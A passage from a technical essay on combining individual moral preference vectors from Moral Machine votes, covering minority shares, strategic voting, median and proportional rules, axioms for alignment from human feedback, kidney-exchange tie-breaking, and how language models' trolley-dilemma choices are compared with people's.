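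A voter's variance depends on how often each kind of outcome appears in the set used to measure it. Suppose one voter cares only about pets and two others care only about children. The options differ by one pet in a tenth of the dilemmas and by one child in half of them. If each voter's variance is scaled to 1, the pet lover gets a weight of 3.2 and each of the others gets 1.4. In a choice between a pet and a child, the pet lover then outvotes the other two by 3.2 to 2.8, only because the researchers asked about pets less often. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's initial beliefs about which options might arise, but a website's designers would have to decide whose beliefs to use.

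Rescaling within each dilemma would avoid this dependence on other dilemmas. But when a dilemma has only two outcomes, rescaling reduces each voter's preference to a single vote for one side, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show can lead to cycles. Suppose four voters rank three outcomes C, B, A, three rank them A, C, B, and three rank them B, A, C. Then B beats A by seven votes to three, C beats B by seven to three, and A beats C by six to four. A car that followed these majorities would have no consistent ranking of the three outcomes. Fixing one length per voter in advance and then averaging always produces a consistent ranking, which is an advantage of the mean vector.

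Another objection is that some people may have more at stake than others, and equal variance hides this. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise a version of this objection for moral theories. On this version, only people can be treated unfairly, so it is not unfair to outweigh a theory on which most choices are unimportant. Voters are people, so equal say is easier to defend for them than for theories.

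*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by another collaborator on the project, is less confident, saying that "in a certain sense, this work failed" because no method was clearly the best. It also notes that a method of this kind can ignore irrelevant outcomes or resist lying only if it lets one person decide everything or sometimes overrides a unanimous preference.

Dividing each feature by its typical spread and then scaling all vectors to the same Euclidean length would probably be fairer to Moral Machine voters than giving the vectors equal ℓ1 norms. Discarding the original length loses little information for people with only 13 votes. With hundreds of votes per person, the length is informative, and scaling up the short vector of someone who clicked at random gives noise the same weight as another person's considered view. Many such vectors would roughly cancel out in a large population,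 but a handful could change the result in a panel of a few dozen people, such as the one for 412 Food Rescue.

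## Minorities, strategic voting and other ways to combine vectors

Giving every vector the same length treats voters equally in the average, but a minority can still get much less than its share of the decisions. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* shows this for a population of two groups, where everyone in a group has the same preference vector and every vector has a Euclidean length of 1. It assumes that outcomes are spread evenly in all directions around zero, so the difference vector V between two random outcomes is equally likely to point in any direction.

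### How many disputes a minority wins

A voter prefers the first of two outcomes whenever V points within 90 degrees of the voter's own vector, which covers half of all directions. If two voters' vectors are an angle θ apart, their halves coincide except in two wedges, each θ wide, on opposite sides of the circle. The voters disagree when V falls in either wedge, which has a probability of 2θ/2π, so

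share of pairs on which they agree = 1 − θ/π

The formula also holds with more than two features, because only the part of V that lies in the plane of the two vectors affects how they rank the outcomes.

The mean vector lies between the two groups' vectors. If φ is its angle from the majority's vector, its decision differs from the majority's in a share φ/π of all cases. The groups' vectors are an angle θ apart, so the groups disagree in a share θ/π of cases, and the minority wins φ/θ of those disputes.

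Suppose 70 voters care only about adults and have the vector (1, 0), while 30 care only about children and have the vector (0, 1). The mean vector is (0.7, 0.3), which is 23.2 degrees from the majority's vector. The minority therefore wins 23.2/90 of the disputes, or 26%, although it makes up 30% of the population. Its share falls further as the groups move apart:

| Angle between the groups | Decisions in dispute | Angle between the mean and the majority | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
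|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 7.3° | 4% |

When the groups are nearly opposed, the minority's vectors mostly shorten the mean instead of changing its direction. If the groups were exactly opposed, the mean would be (0.4, 0), which ranks every pair the same way the majority does.

A defender of averaging could object that counting disputes treats them all as equally important. At 90 degrees, the minority tends to win the disputes it cares about most. If each dispute is weighted by the gap between a group's own scores for the two outcomes, the minority wins 39% of its total and the majority wins 92% of its own. This defence fails at 150 degrees, where the minority wins mainly when the majority is almost indifferent, and the minority's weighted share is only 11%.

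### When voters misreport their preferences

The analysis so far assumes that everyone reports honestly. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* then lets each group report any vector of length 1, and assumes that each group wants the mean of the reported vectors to agree with its true vector as often as possible.

If the majority stays honest, the minority in the 90-degree example can gain a little by exaggerating. It can report (−0.43, 0.90), as if each adult saved were a loss. This turns the mean as far as any report can, by 25.4 degrees instead of 23.2, and raises the share of disputes the minority wins from 26% to 28%.

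The majority can do much more, because 30 of its 70 voters can cancel whatever the minority reports by reporting the exact opposite. The other 40 then report honestly, and the mean points exactly in the majority's direction. In the paper, all 70 instead report the same vector, which is (0.90, −0.43) in this example, with the same result. On a website, a voter could cancel someone else's vector by answering every dilemma the opposite way, since reversing all the votes reverses the estimate.

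An equilibrium is a pair of reports, one from each group, where neither group could do better by changing only its own. The paper considers only groups that don't choose their reports at random. The majority can always get its way completely, so it must do so in any equilibrium, and the minority wins no disputes.

An equilibrium exists only if

angle between the groups < 180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α))

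where α is the minority's share of the population. For a 30% minority, the limit is 154.6 degrees, and for a 45% minority it is 125.1 degrees. Beyond the limit, the minority can usefully pull the mean either clockwise or anticlockwise. The majority can lean against only one of these pulls, so the minority switches to the other, the majority adjusts, and the reports never settle.

### What these results depend on

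Without a cap on vector length, a single voter could control the mean by reporting an enormous vector, though another voter could outdo it with a longer one. With a cap, any group with more than half the voters could still control the mean. The cancelling argument works for any measure of length, including an ℓ1 norm of B, as long as every vector has the same length. If honest vectors differ in length, the minority's share also changes. If the 30% minority's vectors were twice as long as the majority's, the minority would win 45% of disputes at 90 degrees instead of 26%.

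The percentages also assume that outcomes are spread evenly in all directions. The mean vector (0.7, 0.3) favors three children over one adult, but one adult over two children. If every dilemma pitted equal numbers of adults and children against each other, the minority would never win. Moral Machine's dilemmas mostly use small whole-number counts, so the figures in the table are not predictions for them.

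The steering result assumes uniform groups, which is a simplification, and requires one group to contain more than half the population. If three groups of equal size disagree, none of them can cancel the other two when those two push the mean in the same direction. Voters must also know roughly where the mean lies and how large the groups are. The paper argues informally that voters who know this need not collude, because each person's best report already serves the group. Moral Machine visitors had little reason to vote strategically because no car would use their votes, but that could change if a manufacturer announced that it would use them.

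### Medians and random dictators

The next table applies other ways of combining vectors to the same 30% minority, with honest voters.

| Rule | How it decides | Disputes the minority wins at 90° | Disputes the minority wins at 150° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean vector | Averages each weight | 26% | 13% |
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the middle value of each weight | 0% | 0% |
| Geometric median | Finds the vector with the smallest total distance to all voters' vectors | 0% | 0% |
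| Random dictator | Uses the vector of one voter drawn at random | 30% on average | 30% on average |
| Majority vote among models | Each voter's model votes on each pair | 0% | 0% |

If more than half the voters have the same vector, both medians equal that vector. The medians limit how far one extreme voter can move the result, but they also remove the influence that an honest minority has on the mean.

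The coordinate-wise median has another flaw: it can rank an outcome below an alternative that every voter likes less. For example, three voters might have the vectors (3, −1, −1), (−1, 3, −1) and (−1, −1, 3). If one outcome is ahead by 1 on every feature, each voter gives it a score 1 higher than the alternative. But the median of every weight is −1, so the median vector gives it a score 3 lower. This cannot happen with the mean or the geometric median.

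The coordinate-wise median could also discard most of what Moral Machine voters care about. Estimates from few votes under an ℓ1 bound contain many zeros. If more than half the voters have zero weight on a feature, its median weight is also zero.

A random dictator gives a minority influence in proportion to its size and gives nobody a reason to lie, because a voter's report matters only if that voter is drawn. But if one draw settled the policy for good, a 30% minority would have a 70% chance of losing every dispute. A new draw for each decision avoids this, but then two identical accidents could end differently because the computer drew different voters. The rule also keeps all the errors in the chosen voter's estimated vector, whereas averaging across voters would partly cancel them.

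### Voting among the models at decision time

Another option, called virtual democracy, is to keep every voter's model and hold a vote among the models whenever a decision comes up. In the food-donation system in *WeBuildAI*, each participant's model ranks the organisations that could receive a donation, and the Borda count combines the rankings. Averaging the models in advance is unnecessary when there are only a few dozen of them and the decision isn't an emergency.

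If models vote by ranking the outcomes and there are only two, a majority with identical preferences wins every dispute, so minorities that report their preferences honestly do better under the mean vector. With more outcomes, a compromise can win. Suppose 70 models rank four outcomes W, X, Y, Z and the other 30 rank them X, Y, Z, W. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last, W gets 210 points and X gets 230. X, the majority's second choice, wins because the minority ranks W last.

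This compromise is easy to manipulate. If the 70 voters get their models to rank X last (W, Y, Z, X), X falls to 90 points and W wins with 210. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* warns that replacing the average with a Borda count does not necessarily prevent strategic voting.

The Borda count has an advantage when the models are inaccurate. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng and colleagues (2019) asked which voting rules would usually pick the same winner from predicted rankings as from people's true ones. They assumed that each predicted ranking is a noisy copy of the voter's true ranking under the Mallows model, in which each additional pair in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. They proved that the Borda count is robust to such errors, but that no rule that always follows a consistent set of pairwise majorities is.

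The Borda count is less sensitive to errors because swapping two neighbouring outcomes in one ranking moves only one point from one to the other. Over many voters, such errors do little to a clear lead. In a rule based on majorities, two errors can flip a 51 to 49 contest and change the final ranking. The result assumes that errors are independent and centred on each voter's true ranking. If all the models leave out a feature that people care about, their errors will be in the same direction and the Borda count can't remove them.

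### Sharing out a sequence of decisions

A minority that would lose every vote under majority rule can still get its share of decisions if the voting rule takes past decisions into account. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) study such rules in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*. In each round, voters approve one or more of the available outcomes. If 30% of voters agree with one another in every round, the rule should choose an outcome they approve in at least 30% of rounds.

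Take ten decisions on which the 70 voters and the 30 voters always disagree. Each of the paper's three rules gives the majority seven decisions and the minority three, but they get there differently:

- Sequential Phragmén counts each decision as a load of 1, shared among voters who approve it, and picks the outcome that leaves its supporters with the lowest load. The minority wins the third decision, the sixth, and one of the last two.
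- The Method of Equal Shares gives every voter a budget of 1 and charges 10 for each decision. The majority's 70 voters pay a seventh each and run out of money after seven decisions, so the minority wins the last three.
- Proportional Approval Voting picks the whole sequence at once. A voter's first approved decision is worth 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and the rule maximises the total.

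Only the first of these methods could work for cars, because the second requires knowing the total number of decisions in advance and the third requires knowing every dilemma. Their formal guarantees also differ. Sequential Phragmén ensures that enough decisions have the approval of someone in the group, though not necessarily the same person each time. The other two ensure that at least one member approves of that many decisions.

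These guarantees cover all decisions, including the ones everyone agrees on. If the two groups agree on 50 decisions out of 100 and dispute the rest, the minority already approves of half the results, which is more than its 30% share. Proportional Approval Voting then decides all 50 disputes in the majority's favor. A proportional rule can therefore give a minority less than the mean vector would.

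Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on Moral Machine data. Because 13 votes per person are too few to model each person well, they trained one model for each of 197 countries and treated the countries as voters. They generated 100 rounds with 100 alternatives each, and in each round every country approved the alternative its model ranked highest. For comparison, they trained a single model on 100 responses from each country.

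The combined model made the same choice as simple approval voting, which picks the most approved alternative, in 84% of rounds. Its decisions satisfied the countries about as unequally as approval voting did. The three proportional rules and two similar ones from earlier work spread satisfaction far more evenly and left the least satisfied quarter of countries better off. Training the model on equal amounts of data from each country therefore did not make it combine their views proportionally.

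The researchers chose alternatives that caused disagreement, because random ones usually led to very similar preferences across countries. The gain on ordinary dilemmas would probably be smaller. They compared the rules with a model fitted to pooled votes, not with the average of the 197 countries' vectors, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about averaging. They describe the experiment as small and say it does not show that such models are fit to automate moral decisions.

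Taking turns seems reasonable for food donations, where an organisation that misses out today can receive the next delivery. It is harder to defend for accidents, because whether a pedestrian lives could depend on which group of voters won the previous dispute. Proportional rules of this kind also cannot be strategy-proof. Under the Method of Equal Shares, for example, a voter can pretend not to approve an outcome that is sure to win and save their voting budget for later decisions.

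### Strategy-proof learning in AI alignment

A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (Liu and Moitra, 2021) states the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, by which a rule that doesn't use chance and lets any of three or more candidates win is strategy-proof only if one fixed voter's favorite always wins.

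Liu and Moitra limit the damage colluding voters can do by making assumptions about the honest voters. If honest rankings follow a Mallows model around one central ranking, and at most 10% of voters collude, their method can still estimate that ranking. The colluders' influence grows roughly in proportion to their share of the voters and doesn't depend on the number of candidates. But people rarely share one central ranking on contested moral questions, and this method would treat a sincere minority with a different view much like colluders.

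Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study a setting very close to individual preference vectors. Each of k people has a linear reward function whose weights have a bounded ℓ2 norm, and each compares pairs of outcomes according to the Bradley-Terry model. The system tries to maximise the average of their rewards. In the worst case, one strategic person can ruin the result by pretending to care strongly about a feature that nobody, including them, cares about. But any fully strategy-proof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average reward.

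One compromise is to fit a vector to each person's comparisons, surround it with a region of plausible vectors, and take coordinate-wise medians across people. The system then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward over these medians. If each person makes n comparisons of d features, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover all relevant directions.

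The guarantee also requires that the system can set every feature independently. For example, if three voters weigh adults and children at (1, 1), (0, 3) and (3, 3), the coordinate-wise median is (1, 3). In a choice between two adults and one child, the system then saves the child. The first voter would rather save the two adults, and can get that result by reporting (3, 1), which changes the median to (3, 3). If the system could decide separately whether to save adults and whether to save children, only the sign of each median weight would matter, and the false report would not change the decision. But a moral dilemma forces a trade-off, so the assumption fails in the cases people vote on.

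Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that the result approaches the best average reward as the numbers of people and comparisons grow. This relies on the median being close to the mean in a large population. In the two-group example, however, the median stays at (1, 0) and the mean at (0.7, 0.3) no matter how many people join in the same proportions.

### Axioms for a single shared vector

Developers of language models usually skip the individual vectors and fit one reward model to everybody's comparisons. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests this approach against two requirements. Pareto optimality requires the shared model to rank one outcome above another if every voter prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's preferences on all pairs form a ranking that some vector can produce, the model produces that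 ranking.

They proved that fitting a single vector by minimising a convex loss, as the Bradley-Terry model does, can violate both requirements, even if every voter supplies a complete ranking that follows from their own vector.

A version of their example shows how unanimity can fail. Suppose 60% of voters have the vector (1, 1), 40% have (−1, 0), and the outcomes lie at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The two groups rank these in opposite orders, and the best-fitting shared vector points along (1, 0). Now suppose each outcome has a near-copy, with the copy of the last one at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups prefer this copy to the original, but the difference is so small that it hardly affects the fit. If the copies are close enough to the originals, the shared vector stays close to (1, 0) and ranks this copy below the original, even though every voter prefers it.

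Averaging the individual vectors avoids this failure. The mean vector's gap is the average of the voters' gaps, so it is positive if all of theirs are. The average here is (0.2, 0.6), which ranks the copy higher.

The mean vector violates majority consistency, but so does any rule that lets a minority win some of the disputes. If 70 voters form one uniform group, the axiom requires the shared model to follow their vector on every pair. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out that the result must switch entirely from one group's direction to the other's when a group's share passes 50%, and they doubt that this is always desirable.

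Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both requirements. It counts how many pairwise contests each outcome wins, then fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the remaining outcome with the most wins, among those that could be ranked there by some vector without violating a unanimous preference. The rule requires the majority preference on every pair, though researchers could predict missing preferences by first fitting a vector to each voter.

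Hollender and Kraiczy asked whether changing the model or the data would let ordinary fitting satisfy Pareto optimality. A more flexible model isn't enough, because violations remain possible with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of limited size. A norm constraint can even make the fitted vector contradict the voter when there is only one, as a tight bound did in the earlier example of a voter with two votes. Disagreement among several voters has a similar effect, because a large gap on a disputed pair fits one side's votes badly.

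Better data can guarantee that the best-fitting vector respects unanimous preferences. This holds if the comparisons cover all directions evenly, all difference vectors have the same length, and at least two voters have different directions. The vector can still violate majority consistency, and if the lengths vary with direction, it can also violate unanimous preferences. Moral Machine dilemmas are far from meeting these conditions because they involve varying numbers of characters.

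Developers can also measure how badly a linear model conflicts with the axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) adds an adjustment to each outcome's score and finds the smallest total adjustment that satisfies both axioms. For example, if three outcomes have values of 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, no weight can rank the middle one first, but raising its score can. The adjustments for new outcomes are unknown, so the researchers also fit a vector that violates the axioms in few cases without any adjustments. On a dataset of real preferences, this vector had 16% fewer violations than a Bradley-Terry fit.

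### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. They assume each person votes according to their own Bradley-Terry model, in which a larger β means that votes follow utilities more closely.

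No method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no alternative beats in pairwise votes, achieves this bound. Standard RLHF and direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, have a worst-case distortion of at least about β. If the trained model must also stay close to the original one, their distortion can grow exponentially with β or be unbounded, depending on which pairs people compare.

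Less noise makes the worst case worse because, when people vote consistently, their choices show which option they prefer but very little about how much they prefer it. A method therefore can't distinguish a mild majority preference from a strong minority one. The definition of distortion also assumes that different people's utilities share a common scale, which votes alone cannot establish.

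## Using a combined vector to state a community's moral view

A system can use a combined vector to decide cases, researchers can use it to measure how closely an AI model's choices match people's, and it can represent one community in a vote among several. The vector must meet different requirements for each use. A vector that ranks outcomes correctly with weights of the wrong size, for example, may still work well for deciding cases, but it would be a poor standard to measure an AI model against.

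### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Many patients who need a kidney have a willing but medically incompatible donor. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. Suppose pair 2 could swap with either pair 1 or pair 3. Two patients receive a kidney either way, so maximising the number of transplants doesn't determine which swap to choose.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used survey answers to break such ties. They asked 100 online workers which features of a patient should count. Age came up 80 times (the question had mentioned it as an example), health-related behaviour 53 times and general health 44 times. The researchers turned these into three contrasts: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Another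 289 workers then compared the eight possible patients in all 28 pairs.

Freedman and colleagues fitted a single Bradley-Terry model to all respondents' answers. The model gives each type of patient a score p, and a random respondent picks type i over type j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). This is the logistic model described earlier, with p equal to e^(β·x).

| Patient | Fitted score | Alternative weight |
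|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, had cancer | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, often drinks, healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, often drinks, had cancer | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, rarely drinks, had cancer | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70, often drinks, healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70, often drinks, had cancer | 0.003 | 0.993 |

They also fitted a version in which three weights determine all eight scores. The published table seems to print these scores beside the wrong patients, because the effects of the three features multiply correctly only if the scores are moved to other rows. In the corrected order, the scores imply a preference vector of about 2.4 for being young, 2.0 for drinking rarely and 1.2 for not having had cancer.

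The program first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. Among the solutions that reach this number, it picks the one with the highest total score. The scores can affect who receives a kidney that day, but not how many people do. Freedman and colleagues imposed this limit because nobody in the survey had compared, for example, two patients of one type with three of another.

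In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. With the scores, patients of the top type found a match nearly twice as often as those of the bottom type. Almost all of this effect was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, since other pairs usually found a match anyway.

The fitted scores need not measure social value, as Noothigattu and colleagues objected. Freedman and colleagues agree that the first patient in the table is not necessarily four times as important as the second. They therefore repeated the simulation with the alternative weights, which keep the order but make the differences between patients tiny, and the results barely changed. The two sets of weights can lead to different choices. If the choice is between treating the first and last patients in the table or the second and third, the first and last have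 the higher total under the fitted scores (1.003 against 0.339), but the second and third have the higher total under the alternative weights (1.997 against 1.993). Such cases must have made little difference in the simulations.

The sizes of the scores would matter a great deal if the program could weigh the number of patients against their scores. The seven fitted scores below the top one add up to 0.48, so treating one patient of the top type would count for more than treating one of each of the other seven types.

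A follow-up paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), replaced the single set of scores with a normal distribution of preference vectors fitted to the same answers. With fixed scores, the program always favours the first type over the third, even though some respondents preferred the third. With the distribution, the program draws a vector at random whenever a new pair joins the exchange and uses it to score the patients who could receive that pair's kidney. The vector represents a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor.

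Freedman judged each transplant by where the recipient's type stood in the drawn vector's ranking of the eight types. The median over 50 simulations was 3.24 with random vectors, 3.66 with fixed scores and 4.06 with no scores, where lower is better. This comparison favours random vectors because it ranks recipients by the same vectors that the method is designed to satisfy. A better argument for random vectors is that they spread the chances of a match more widely without reducing the number of transplants, whereas fixed scores matched nearly every patient of the top type. As with a random dictator, the drawback is that two identical patients can fare differently because of the draw.

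Neither paper recommends using its weights on real patients. Freedman says that the online workers "are assuredly not representative of society in general", and both papers say that a real exchange should involve doctors and the people it serves.

### How an AMCE differs from a mean vector

Researchers who compare AI models with people mostly use another summary, the average marginal component effect (AMCE). Political scientists proposed it in 2014, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, for surveys in which people choose between options that differ in several ways. For a feature A,

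AMCE = average of [P(option chosen, with A) − P(same option chosen, without A)]

The average covers all respondents, all combinations of the option's other features, and all the alternatives it might face. The 49-point preference for young characters in the Moral Machine data is an AMCE. One side must survive, so when young characters face elderly ones, a 49-point preference means voters save the young about 74.5% of the time and the elderly 25.5%.

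Researchers can calculate an average marginal component effect (AMCE) without fitting a vector to each voter, which avoids the problem of separable votes. The AMCE also limits each voter's influence, however long that voter's vector would be, because no one can choose an outcome more than 100% of the time.

The size of an AMCE, however, depends on which dilemmas people see. Suppose a voter always saves the larger group and uses age only to break ties. If the groups are always the same size, this voter's AMCE for youth is 100 points. If half the dilemmas have unequal groups, and the young are equally likely to be the larger or the smaller group, the AMCE falls to 50 points although the voter's preferences haven't changed.

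An AMCE can even point against the majority, as Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*. Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, reproduces their example of five voters ranking male and female candidates from parties R and D:

| Rank | Three voters | Two voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, party R | Woman, party D |
| 2 | Woman, party R | Woman, party R |
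| 3 | Man, party D | Man, party D |
| 4 | Woman, party D | Man, party R |

Three of the five prefer the man when both candidates belong to the same party. For them, being a man moves a candidate up one place, which raises the chance of beating a random opponent by 25 percentage points (counting a tie with an identical candidate as half a win). For the other two, it moves the candidate down two places and lowers the chance by 50 points. The AMCE of being a man is therefore (3 × 25 − 2 × 50)/5, or −5 points. It is negative even though the majority prefers the man, because the AMCE mixes the direction of preferences with their strength. The majority uses sex only to choose between candidates of the same party, while the minority cares about sex more than party.

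*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections* defends the AMCE as the effect of a feature on a candidate's expected vote share. This interpretation also holds in the example, where a party facing a random opponent would lose five points on average by nominating a man. But a community's moral view is not a vote share, and readers could easily take a small positive AMCE for saving women to mean that most people would rather save women. Moral Machine reduces this risk by including dilemmas between women and men whose other characteristics match, although the signals and the car's passengers still vary.

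### Comparing language models with people

In an early comparison, *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) put the dilemmas to four language models as text. Takemoto summarised each model's choices with nine AMCEs, covering the site's six contrasts and preferences about swerving, passengers and obeying the law, then measured the Euclidean distance between each model's nine values and the worldwide human ones. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest and Google's PaLM 2 was furthest. GPT-4's preferences mostly favoured the same side as people's but were more extreme.

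*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) reports the most extensive comparison, covering 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The distance from the human values is proportional to size^(−0.10), so a model ten times as large is about 21% closer, and halving the distance takes a thousandfold increase in size. When the fit allows for differences between model families, the estimated distance is about 1.4 for a model with a billion parameters and about 0.7 for one with a trillion.

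Size accounts for half of the variation in distance on a logarithmic scale. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, though the fitted equation implies that their advantage shrinks from about 30% at a billion parameters to 9% at 100 billion. After accounting for size, Takemoto found no improvement with later release dates. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the study provides little evidence about longer trends, and it doesn't cover models released since. The sizes of the proprietary models are also estimates.

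Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, compared 19 models with individual countries, using 460 dilemmas translated into 107 languages. They described each model, in each language, by six shares, such as how often it saved the young rather than the elderly, and measured the distance between these shares and a country's. Each share is between 0 and 1, so the greatest possible distance is √6, or about 2.45. For countries with several languages, they averaged the distances, weighting each language by its number of speakers.

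Only three models, all versions of Meta's Llama 3, had an overall distance from people below 0.6. GPT-4o Mini was the furthest, mainly because its answers were close to all or nothing. Models were generally no further from people in less widely spoken languages. Llama 3.1 70B, the closest model, had a distance of 0.37 in Luxembourgish, compared with 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish.

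These country comparisons are approximate. A model's answers in Spanish stand for both Spain and Mexico, so any difference between the model's distances from the two countries comes from the human data or from other languages spoken in those countries. Jin and colleagues also caution that the human data describe how people respond and don't prescribe how a system should act.

### What a small distance can hide

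The distance combines several disagreements into one number and ignores their direction. Suppose people's AMCEs are 0.40 for saving the young and 0.10 for saving women:

| Who is choosing | Young over elderly | Women over men | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| A model that tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| A model with the same preferences, twice as strong | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
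| A model that prefers men | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.20 |

The model that prefers men comes closest to the human preferences, although it reverses one of them. The model that chooses at random is no further away than a model whose preferences all match people's in direction but not in strength.

A model can also match the human averages while differing from people in which young characters it saves, and why. PaLM 2 sometimes chose the smaller group, and when Takemoto prompted it for reasons, its explanation was often that fewer people would die. It gave the same explanation when both groups were the same size.

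A model's answers may not come from stable preferences. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models the same five moral questions 161 times, each time restricting the combinations of answers they could give. He then checked whether a fixed set of preferences could explain each model's choices. Only seven models were more consistent than 95% of randomly generated answers, and about two would pass that test by chance. The restrictions could force even a consistent model into some contradictions, and these models are now old, but the result is a reason to check consistency before treating a model's averages as its moral view. Wording also affects the answers. When Jin and colleagues rephrased dilemmas in five ways for two Llama models, at least four of the five answers agreed in only 76% of cases.

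Models' refusals to answer create another difficulty. Takemoto's 2023 study discarded them and left out one version of Llama 2 that gave almost no valid answers. Jin and colleagues wrote the start of each answer so that the model had to complete it with a choice. Refusing to choose between a man and a woman may be the answer that best respects equality, but neither method can credit a model for it.

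The human average can also be the wrong target. A model that followed the German ethics commission's rule and ignored age would have an age AMCE of zero. This alone would put it at a distance of at least 0.49 from the human values, compared with a typical distance of 0.7 for the largest models.

### Countries as voters

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, September 2026) uses combined vectors to represent communities in a vote. Dong and colleagues ask which options a society should consent to, given what its members accept. The society can consent to any number of options, including none, and someone else later decides which of them to carry out. They propose three reasons to withhold consent from an option: too few voters approve of it, it imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

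One test used a separate Bradley-Terry model for each country, with 24 weights fitted to all of that country's Moral Machine votes. The test excluded countries with fewer than 1,000 complete dilemmas and those whose model correctly predicted fewer than half of the country's votes, which left 137 countries with one ballot each. The options were 100 "policies", each a list of 24 random numbers between −1 and 1. A country's score for a policy was the sum of its weights multiplied by the policy's corresponding numbers. In half of the 60 simulated elections, countries approved the 20, 30 or 40 policies they scored highest. In the rest, they approved policies that matched their preferences on more than half of the dilemmas they felt strongly about.

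To protect minorities, the basic rule lets a group of countries block a policy if they all disapprove of it and all prefer enough of the same alternatives. A larger group needs fewer alternatives. Suppose 41 countries, or 30%, disapprove of a policy and the other 96 approve. The 41 can block it if they all prefer the same 71 or more policies to it. Dong and colleagues favour a variant that compares the group's size with the number of approving countries, not the total. The group's share is then 41/96, or 43%, so 58 preferred policies are enough. Under this variant, a policy needs the approval of at least half the countries to pass.

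In all 60 elections, the basic rule passed at least one policy that most countries disapproved of. The variant never did, because its design prevents it. Every election had at least one policy that all 137 countries approved, but both rules also passed policies that some countries rejected. Adding a step that compares policies in pairs removed those policies.

These rules use only each country's own ranking and approvals, so a country with a long vector doesn't get the extra influence it would have in an average. But the policies are random numbers, not real proposals, so the experiment tests voting rules and doesn't show what the world would accept.

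In ten elections, each country approved only its top 20 policies out of 100, and at least one policy was in the top 20 of every country. This would be practically impossible unless the 137 country vectors pointed in similar directions. The similarity may reflect real agreement between countries. It may also arise because visitors to a self-driving car website that began in English are more alike across countries than their compatriots are, and because combining a country's votes removes the disagreements within it.

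A second dataset, which contains the weights that 301 individuals gave to features of kidney patients, suggests that the last explanation matters. In 37 of 60 elections on this dataset, simple majority approval passed options that the basic rule would have blocked to protect a minority. This happened in none of the Moral Machine elections. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two datasets differ in subject and in how voters approve options. Still, a vote among countries can't protect a minority that is outnumbered in all of them.

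### Who the vector speaks for

People chose to visit Moral Machine, and Takemoto notes that the data mostly reflect participants in Western countries. Millions of votes reduce random error but don't correct for who took part. Suppose younger adults save the child 80% of the time and older adults 60%. If three quarters of a country's visitors are younger adults, the site's average is 75%, and more visitors in the same proportions won't change it. But if only 40% of the country's adults are in the younger group, the true average is 68%. Researchers could reweight the votes by age, but they can't easily adjust for whatever made some people interested in the site.

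Each method of combining votes produces a different "human" standard. If each country counts once, a resident of a country of one million people has a thousand times the influence of a resident of a country of one billion. The minimum of 1,000 dilemmas is also only about 77 full sessions, so a few dozen visitors could determine a country's vote. Pooling all votes gives the most weight to the countries with the most visitors, while Jin and colleagues' worldwide score gives the most weight to the most widely spoken languages.

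A combined vector may also not match the preferences of anyone in the community. Suppose a community cares about whether the survivors are the car's passengers and about how many people survive.

| Voters | Weight on saving passengers | Weight on each life |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 45 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Mean vector | 0.2 | 0.5 |

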